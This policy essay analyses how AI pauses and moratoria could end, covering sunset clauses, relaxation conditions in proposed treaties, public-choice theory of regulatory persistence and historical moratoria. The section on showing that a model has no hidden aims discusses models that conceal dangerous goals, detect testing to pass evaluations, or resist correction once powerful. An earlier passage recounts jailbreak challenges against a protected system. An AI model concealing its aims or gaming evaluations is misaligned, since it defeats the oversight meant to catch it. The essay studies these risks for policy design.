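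The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill before Congress introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers could not release such a system unless they took part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would restrict release without pausing training, but it is a useful example of how a sunset clause can go wrong.

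The sunset clause covers the programme but does not mention the ban on releasing systems without taking part in it. If the programme ended, a developer could argue that the ban had ended too. Under a literal reading, however, the ban would remain, and nobody could lawfully release a system because there would be no programme to join. A court would probably avoid that result, but Congress could remove the doubt by giving the ban the same expiry date.

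AI can also change a lot in seven years. Seven years before December 2026, the most advanced language models were systems like GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. Legislators would have evidence for the renewal vote, as Ranchordás recommends, but they would not have to act on it before the seventh year.

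A duty to review a rule is weaker than an expiry date. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require a Commerce Department official to review safety regulations at least once a year. At least every two years, the official would also have to consider raising the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers. If the official changed nothing, the existing rules would stay in force.

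Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a much shorter delay that would apply separately to each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but supported laws to slow the automation of AI research. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Meanwhile, they could keep training and continue their research with older models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

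The wait for each model would end without a vote, even if the law requiring these waits were permanent, so a wait would be easier to undo than most of the restrictions discussed so far. However, Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. The agency could extend it repeatedly without asking Congress, unless the law set a maximum.

A waiting period would also cause only a modest delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock,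 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Amodei had suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, even one extra year would probably require a wait of six months or more for each model. An agency would have to at least double the initial wait to gain that year, and it would need some basis for deciding when to shorten the wait again.

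## Pauses that end when a condition is met

A pause can also end when somebody passes a stated test, whatever the date. Finke calls such a test a relaxation condition. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT came with one. OpenAI could make all the required changes itself, and a single authority decided whether they were good enough.

An AI pause would probably need a much vaguer test, such as whether more capable systems are safe. The burden of proof could then matter more than the evidence. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance that a new system would cause a catastrophe, and further research doesn't change that. The pause would continue indefinitely if developers had to show that the risk is below 1%, but it would end at once if the government had to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. The outcome also depends on who decides. An official who would be blamed for a catastrophe, but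 not for a delay, will probably ask for more evidence of safety than a minister responsible for economic growth.

### California's wait for a waste site

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The law, set out in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, requires the state's Energy Commission to find that a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature, where either house can reject the finding. A companion provision sets a similar condition about reprocessing spent fuel.

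The law exempted four reactors that utilities were already building, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. All four opened between 1983 and 1986, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). San Onofre's owners retired its two reactors in 2013. Diablo Canyon was due to close by 2025, but a 2022 state law allows one of its reactors to run until 2029 and the other until 2030.

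The commission has never made the finding. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, recounts that the utility PG&E challenged the moratorium. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, because states may judge the economics of nuclear power even though its safety is a federal matter. The analysis adds that the federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, but technical, legal and managerial problems stalled the site Congress chose at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Unlike OpenAI in Italy, California and the companies that might have wanted to build there depended on somebody else to meet the condition and could do little about the delay.

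The moratorium also discouraged the state from studying the nuclear power it was giving up. According to state Assembly member Lisa Calderon, agencies planning for carbon-free electricity left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 scenarios because of the ban. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that Calderon introduced a bill in February 2026 to allow reactor technologies that the federal government had licensed since 2005. By mid-April, legislators had reduced it to a study of nuclear power's potential. The governor signed the bill in September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), but the moratorium remains in force after fifty years.

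Each side treats those fifty years as evidence for its own view. In Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, the head of an anti-nuclear group argues that the state is no closer to a responsible solution for the waste and should keep the ban. Calderon argues that California made its choice for the technologies and needs of another era. The law is working as its drafters intended if permanent disposal is the right test, but if plants can safely store their fuel for decades in the meantime, the lack of a disposal site is a poor reason not to build.

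In April 2026, New Jersey's legislators replaced a nuclear waste disposal requirement, which nobody could meet, with a requirement for safe storage, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Wisconsin had repealed its own disposal condition in 2016. Both restrictions ended because legislators changed the law, without anyone meeting the original condition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that, in the past ten years, nearly half the states that restricted nuclear power have lifted their restrictions.

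Formally lifting a nuclear moratorium may have little effect. The Wisconsin Radio Network's *Gov Walker signs bill lifting Wisconsin's nuclear moratorium* (2016) reported that when the governor signed the repeal, he knew of nobody who wanted to build a reactor in the state. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quoted Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, as saying that no California power company had "the slightest interest" in more plants at that cost. The moratorium may therefore have prevented less than its length suggests. AI developers would be much keener to restart, so they would push harder for a condition to be met or rewritten.

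### Finke's tests for ending an AI agreement

Finke looked for precedents in nine treaties, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them states criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a time limit runs out or a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. This is not very surprising, because several of the treaties, including the ban on biological weapons, prohibit things that their supporters hoped nobody would ever resume. A temporary AI pause would need criteria for ending it.

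Finke proposes four standards for judging a condition:

- **Accuracy:** signatories should be able to meet the condition if they have dealt with the danger, and only then. This has to hold even if companies look for loopholes or opponents of AI try to keep the restriction in place.
- **Verifiability:** all signatories should be able to tell whether somebody has met it.
- **Sovereignty:** states should keep enough control over their own decisions, including a plausible way out, that they don't prefer to cheat.
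- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from it. Finke grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
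|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

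Some of these grades look generous. An absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke notes that a quiet period under restrictions may reveal little about what would happen without them. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also deliberately cause incidents. A global project would let governments balance development against safety research, but they would still have to decide when the project could go further.

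Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only option with high accuracy, but Finke says how best to measure it is an open problem. Signatories could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the estimate if they weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or are more or less cautious overall.

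The council could instead judge narrower technical achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, a complete account of the concepts a network uses to produce its outputs, or a system's ability to withstand attempts at misuse. Finke describes a 2025 test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had required only the first test, its signatories would have relaxed the limit even though the public could defeat the safeguards.

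Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. Governments would limit the compute used for training straight away and set up a new organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

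The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts restrictions before research, because AI moves too fast for governments to study it first.

A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Without a serious outside competitor, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

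The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but it gives governments that want to resume development a reason to obstruct it. They could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could approve the conditions instead. This would help if the obstructive states were not in the subset, but the United States and China almost certainly would be in it.

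### Who decides that the condition is met

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty with the opposite default, a ban with no expiry date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a tenth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4.

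An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. Other members could recommend changes but not vote on them. A technical body could adjust details such as the thresholds, though the council could veto its decisions. If the United States became convinced that development was safe and China did not, the ban would stay. Under Finke's plan, the agreement could end after five years because of the same dispute.

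Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban but leave the details open. Safety researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lifting the ban would also require an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

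Each extra requirement makes the whole set harder to meet. If the four main conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. The real figure would probably be higher, because progress on one condition would help with the others. The draft also sets out detailed steps for building up the ban, but covers the way out, a final stage of building superintelligence safely, in a single sentence.

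The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is shorter and does not specify who would judge whether its conditions are met. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). His description is fair if researchers can meet the requirement, but the prohibition would work like a ban if they can't.

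The wording also bars governments from lifting the prohibition before both conditions are met, but does not require them to lift it afterwards.

Neither condition sets a numerical threshold. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If "broad consensus" meant that nine in ten researchers put that chance below 10%, the condition would not have been met, because only about 62% did.

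Public support is easier to measure, but the result would depend on the question. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That shows support for the first condition, but not how many people would back development once scientists agreed.

### Showing that a model has no hidden aims

Barnett's worry that developers might never prove a system safe, because it could hide its intentions, applies to any condition based on how a model behaves under examination. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A harmless model would pass the regulator's test 95% of the time. A dangerous one can often tell that it is being tested, so it passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

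(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%.

The test barely changes the figure. With a better test, which only 10% of dangerous models would pass, the figure falls to about 1.2%. A second, equally good test that was independent of the first would lower it to about 0.1%. Repeating the first test would lower it much less, because a model that fooled the examiners once could probably do so again. Developers could therefore meet a strict condition only if researchers found several different tests that a deceptive model would usually fail. Examining the computation inside the network might provide one such test.

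Nobody knows how long that will take. Scher and colleagues treat this as a reason to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could still cut short if the problem proves easy. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. This is the option-value argument again, but under their draft, leaders can use the option only if both the United States and China agree to end the halt. Uncertainty can justify another year's delay if researchers are likely to learn something in that year, or if the possible loss is large enough to outweigh the downsides of waiting. But if research stalls, the same reasoning will justify extending the delay every year.

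A pause also prevents researchers from testing the systems that worry them most. Relaxing the limit in steps, as Finke proposes, would partly solve this. Each increase would require evidence only about slightly more capable models, and researchers could study those before the next increase. A mistake at an early step would probably do less harm than a sudden return to unrestricted development. Small steps offer less protection against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because similar models could pass every early test.

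A fixed compute limit also loosens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years under the limit, developers could train models that would have needed 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) times as much compute at the start. Progress would probably slow under a limit, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but even a 1.7-fold improvement each year would compound to about 14-fold over five years. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that improves training methods. Finke's agreement would limit only compute, so AI could become much more capable before the new organisation had settled on any conditions.

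## Why restrictions can outlast their reasons

Even if researchers showed that advanced AI was safe, governments might keep a pause because influential people had come to benefit from it. Public choice, the branch of economics that studies such problems, treats voters, politicians and officials as having interests of their own, just as economists treat shoppers and companies. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out much of the approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

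Public-choice writers often expect governments to add rules more easily than they remove them, a pattern called a regulatory ratchet. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described one in *Going by the Book* (1982). Disasters tend to produce demands for new rules, while rules that have become pointless seldom make the news. Governments do repeal some rules, however, so it is useful to ask which kinds of AI rules would last.

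### Small groups with a lot at stake

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. If a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million customers to five companies, each company gains $20 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists. Each customer loses $10, which is too little to justify an afternoon of campaigning, and would benefit from a repeal even without helping to win it.

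In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since the board was created in 1938.

An AI pause would distribute gains and losses in almost the opposite way. A few developers, chip makers and investors would bear most of the immediate cost, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. Olson's argument therefore implies that a pause would be hard to introduce and easy to end.

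The industry can organise politically. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund, Leading the Future, in 2025. It held $31 million in mid-2026 after passing $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The fund says it supports national regulation of AI, and so far there has been no pause for it to oppose.

Money may buy less influence than Olson's argument suggests. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that politicians were coming to see AI leaders as a liability. Companies and investors also disagree among themselves. In June, President Trump's technology allies split over whether national security justified restricting access to the most advanced models (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

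Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out in *Policy Persistence* that concentrated interests also can't fully explain why rules persist. Farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have won it from scratch, so its earlier existence makes no difference. To explain persistence, economists have to show how introducing a rule changes what people will do to keep it.

### How a rule creates its own defenders

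A rule can outlast its reasons by raising the price of an asset. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that many schemes to help an industry enrich only the people already in it when the scheme starts. Later entrants pay for the benefit in the price of the asset, so they earn only normal profits but would still lose heavily if the scheme ended.

Taxi licences are the usual example. Suppose a city limits their number, and the higher fares earn each owner an extra $20,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer will pay about $400,000 for that income (20,000 / 0.05). The first owner can sell and keep the gain, while the buyer's extra income all goes to interest on the purchase price. If the city then lifts the limit, the buyer loses $400,000 without ever having made an unusual profit. The D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer noted that drivers who lease a licence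 also gain little, because the lease payments absorb the extra earnings.

In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) argued that limits on taxi numbers are nearly impossible to remove, because New York could not deregulate its cabs without wiping out drivers' savings. He praised an Irish plan to give new licences to Dublin's existing licence owners, who could then sell them. Ireland's High Court rejected that plan in 2000, and the government instead lifted the limit altogether. The number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled within two years.

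New York's limit on taxi licences survived but lost much of its effect. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes the city's February 2014 auction of 168 licences, with a minimum bid of $650,000. By 2018 some licences were selling for less than $200,000, because Uber and similar companies, which operated under different rules, had taken passengers from taxis. Developers not covered by a partial AI pause could weaken it in the same way, even if no one repealed it.

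If governments licensed only a few companies to build frontier AI, investors would pay more for those companies' shares. People who bought at the higher price would have a strong reason to oppose opening the market. A pause without such licences would probably give investors less to defend, because the leading developer could no longer improve its models, while rivals could catch up to the permitted limit and compete away its profits. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) similarly argued that if Alaska had simply shared its oil money among residents, people would have moved there until the gain disappeared.

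Coate and Morris gave a different explanation, based on the investments people make because of a policy. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from exports. If it produced for the home market instead, it would earn $13 million with a tariff on imports but only $8 million without one. Switching in either direction costs $1 million, and the tariff costs the public $7 million.

The tariff is worth $2 million to the company if it still makes exports (13 − 1 − 10). If it has already switched, the tariff is worth $4 million, because without it the company would have to pay to switch back (13 − (10 − 1)). Once the company has switched, the tariff's net damage to society, counting the company's profits, also falls from $5 million to $3 million.

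Suppose a politician will support the tariff in return for campaign contributions equal to the net damage. An exporter won't pay $5 million for a tariff worth $2 million to it, but a company that has already switched will pay $3 million for one worth $4 million. The tariff survives only because an earlier government introduced it. This effect disappears if switching is free, and it also depends on the public being unable to organise and lobby against the tariff.

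By the same reasoning, investors would at first press for an AI pause to end. Developers have spent enormous sums on data centres and expect to earn much of that money back from more capable models. During a pause, the chips would age, and companies would invest in products based on permitted models or in inspection services that only a pause requires. Workers might train for jobs that stronger AI would have replaced. After two years, the investors with most of the money at stake would probably still gain from resuming development, but after fifteen years they might not.

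Coate and Morris also found that politicians may reject a temporary policy that would have benefited everyone if they expect it to persist. A government might want a two-year AI pause but refuse it for fear that it would last twenty. Supporters of a short pause therefore have their own reason to make it credible that the pause will end.

Officials can become attached to a rule too. William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that they seek larger budgets. James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), thought they often cared more about their agency's mission and independence. On either view, an agency that only enforced an AI pause would have reason to keep the pause in place. Its staff would also know more than almost anyone about secret training runs, so politicians would depend on their advice about when to end the pause. But agencies don't always get their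 way. The US AI Safety Institute received a new name and new priorities within months of a change of president.

### Crises and unlikely allies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government as a whole grew like a ratchet. It took on new powers during the world wars and the Depression, then gave up many of them, but did not return to its earlier path of growth. People had become used to the larger role, and courts and officials had precedents for using the powers again. New York's rent control, for example, began as a federal wartime measure in 1943 and still covers some flats. But the federal government had dropped nearly all its wartime price controls and rationing by the end of 1947, so even the crises Higgs studied produced many temporary rules.

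If an AI disaster led to a pause, legislators would probably write the law quickly and think little about how to end it. Higgs's account also suggests that they might lift the pause but keep the powers introduced with it, such as registers of advanced chips and inspections of data centres. Companies could then train whatever they liked, but governments would still monitor them. The whole package would be formally reversed, but only partly reversed in practice.

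Some rules last because two different groups support them. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to keep them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even approve of each other.

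Many supporters of a full AI pause, including safety researchers and religious leaders, have moral reasons for backing it, but few would profit from it. Professions whose work AI threatens are the most likely to support a pause for economic reasons. Doctors and lawyers already have strong professional bodies, and states have rarely abolished occupational licences. But these groups might prefer narrower rules that keep AI out of their own work, since those would protect them even after frontier development resumed.

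### When nobody knows who will gain

A rule can survive even if nobody lobbies for it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them, because they don't know beforehand who will gain.

Suppose 100 people vote on lifting a rule, and 40 know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but nobody knows who is who. Each of them therefore has a one-third chance of gaining and a two-thirds chance of losing, with an expected result of

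(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3.

All 60 vote against lifting the rule, so it stays. Lifting it would have benefited 60 people and hurt 40, for a net gain of 20.

The winners could promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 2/3, the 40 losers would break even and the winners would still gain. But after the vote the winners would be a majority and could stop paying. Voters who expect this have little reason to trust the promise.

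Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a change that turns out to hurt most of them. They then learn who has lost, and can vote to reverse it. If they reject a change, they learn nothing and have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this could explain trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed freer trade against the wishes of business, and business later became its strongest defender.

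Lifting an AI pause fits the example fairly well. Developers and their shareholders would expect to gain, while most workers wouldn't know whether stronger AI would raise their pay or replace them, and they would learn little about this while the pause lasted. But the same bias favors whatever arrangement already exists. There is no general pause at present, so uncertainty about who would lose from one makes it harder to introduce.

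The result also depends on how people make the decision. In a vote, the 60 uncertain people outnumber the 40 certain winners. If influence depended on how much each side expected to gain or lose, the winners would prevail, because they expect to gain 40 in total and the uncertain people expect to lose 20 in total. AI developers are good at turning money into influence, so a pause that would survive a referendum might not survive in Congress.

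Fernandez and Rodrik assume that voters can reverse a change that disappoints them. That is reasonable for trade policy, but lifting an AI pause might be irreversible, which would give voters a reason beyond bias to be reluctant to lift it.

### Rules that ended despite their defenders

American transport is the best-known evidence against the ratchet. Until the late 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled air fares and routes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission did much the same for trucking. Trucking companies bought and sold valuable operating licences, as Tullock would have expected. Most airlines opposed deregulation, and the trucking industry and its main union fought it too, but Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and much of trucking in 1980. Trucking companies had to write off the value of their licences.

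Some regulators also supported deregulation. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and 1978, pushed for it, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), gave much of the credit to ideas. Economists largely agreed that the rules raised prices, and politicians of both parties found deregulation a popular cause at a time of high inflation.

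Sam Peltzman, who had helped to develop Stigler's theory, reviewed the record in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989). He thought the theory could explain several of the cases, because some regulated industries no longer had much profit to protect. Airlines that couldn't compete on price had competed by offering more flights, and had spent much of their gains from regulation on flying half-empty planes. Trucking fitted the theory much less well, because companies and unionised drivers were still benefiting a good deal from the rules when deregulation came.

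These cases suggest that broad expert agreement can overcome organised interests. Lifting AI restrictions the same way would require experts to agree that development was safe, and they disagree about that far more than economists disagreed about air fares. Deregulation was also easier to support because Congress could have restored the old rules if it had gone badly.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss raised a different objection in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. They complained that scholars often infer capture just because an industry benefits. To show it properly, a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Few accusations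 of capture meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss added that industries can also capture regulators to weaken rules. It would therefore also be capture if AI developers used their influence to end a pause while the danger remained.

### The capture dispute over AI rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the concern expressed by Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere.

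Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published his outline for frontier AI legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that risk assessments and audits impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half at a start-up with $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had made a similar point about certification in July, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams they would need.

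The strength of the objection depends largely on which companies the rules cover. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Sacks said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models now take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the threshold. The threshold roughly matches Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold every year unless legislators raise it.

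VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. This is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but a low threshold would burden small developers, which leaves Sacks's point about costs unanswered. Fortune (2026) responded to an earlier version of the charge by noting that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. For example, two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, though safety rules are only one reason for that.

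Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had kept advocating regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen report that it recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity because delay is expensive. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), even Sacks suggested in March 2026 that the company might be acting from ideology rather than a desire to block competitors.

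A sincere company can still benefit from the rules it proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Anthropic set the pace while it leads the field and prepares to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks's side also has interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, where many investors would profit from lighter rules.

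Nobody has yet shown capture here by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress has not passed Amodei's proposals, so they have not changed policy. Anthropic and the safety movement are not a united coalition either. Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the October draft from the safety side in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks's charge is better understood as a prediction that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which is plausible for a strict licensing system with a low threshold.

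According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Liability creates no licence for established companies to defend. But it would work poorly for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

### Which AI rules would probably last

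Public choice predicts very different futures for different AI rules, depending on who would defend them by the time they were no longer needed.

| Rule | Likely defenders | Likely opponents | Would it outlast its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier developers | Licensed companies, their investors, the licensing agency, safety groups | Start-ups, developers of open models | Probably |
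| A pause of a year or two | Safety groups | Developers, chip makers, investors | Probably not |
| A worldwide pause of ten years or more | The enforcement agency, threatened professions, companies that had adapted | Whatever remained of the AI industry | Quite possibly |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Security agencies, inspection companies | Data-centre owners | Probably |
| A wait before using each new model | Safety groups, the agency that sets the wait | Leading developers | Probably not, if the wait stays costly to them |

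The prediction for a short pause is the most certain, and the one for a long worldwide pause is much less so. Barnett's fear that a pause would become difficult to reverse is more plausible if the pause is long and worldwide. But no industry as valuable as AI has stopped for that long, and the prospect of enormous profits could attract new companies to replace the old lobby.

Licensing is the restriction most likely to last, and also the one large developers have most reason to accept. A government that chose licensing as a moderate alternative to a pause might therefore find it harder to undo than a pause.

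## How long past moratoria lasted

Barnett's claim that moratoria either end quickly or turn into bans rests on a few historical examples. Three of his examples and several others appear below.

| Case | Start | End | Who could lift it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | The scientists who had agreed to it | The research, under strict guidelines that later loosened |
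| Nuclear tests | November 1958 | September 1961 | Any of three governments, for itself | Testing, soon at a record pace |
| European approvals of genetically modified crops | October 1998 | May 2004 | The European Commission and member states | Imports, but very little farming |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | The US administration | Funding, after case-by-case review |
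| The same funding, second pause | May 2025 | Due to end when new rules are ready | The US administration | No federal money for the most dangerous work |
| Commercial whaling | 1985–86 season | Still in force | Three-quarters of the votes in the whaling commission | Small hunts by a few countries |
| US supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Repeal proposed in July 2026 | The aviation regulator or Congress | Test flights by special permission |
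| Nuclear power in Belgium | 2003 | May 2025 | The Belgian parliament | Permission to build, but no new plants yet |

### Recombinant DNA, a pause that ended well

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group was considering growing the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, because he feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing virus.

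Berg postponed the experiment. On 26 July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and attaching genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Other recombinant DNA research could continue, though Berg's group urged caution with animal DNA. No law backed the request, but scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

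About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, the following February. On the last day they agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines, although they had very little evidence about the risks and some prominent participants opposed the decision. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. These prohibited some experiments and required precautions for others, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. NIH began loosening the rules in 1978. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

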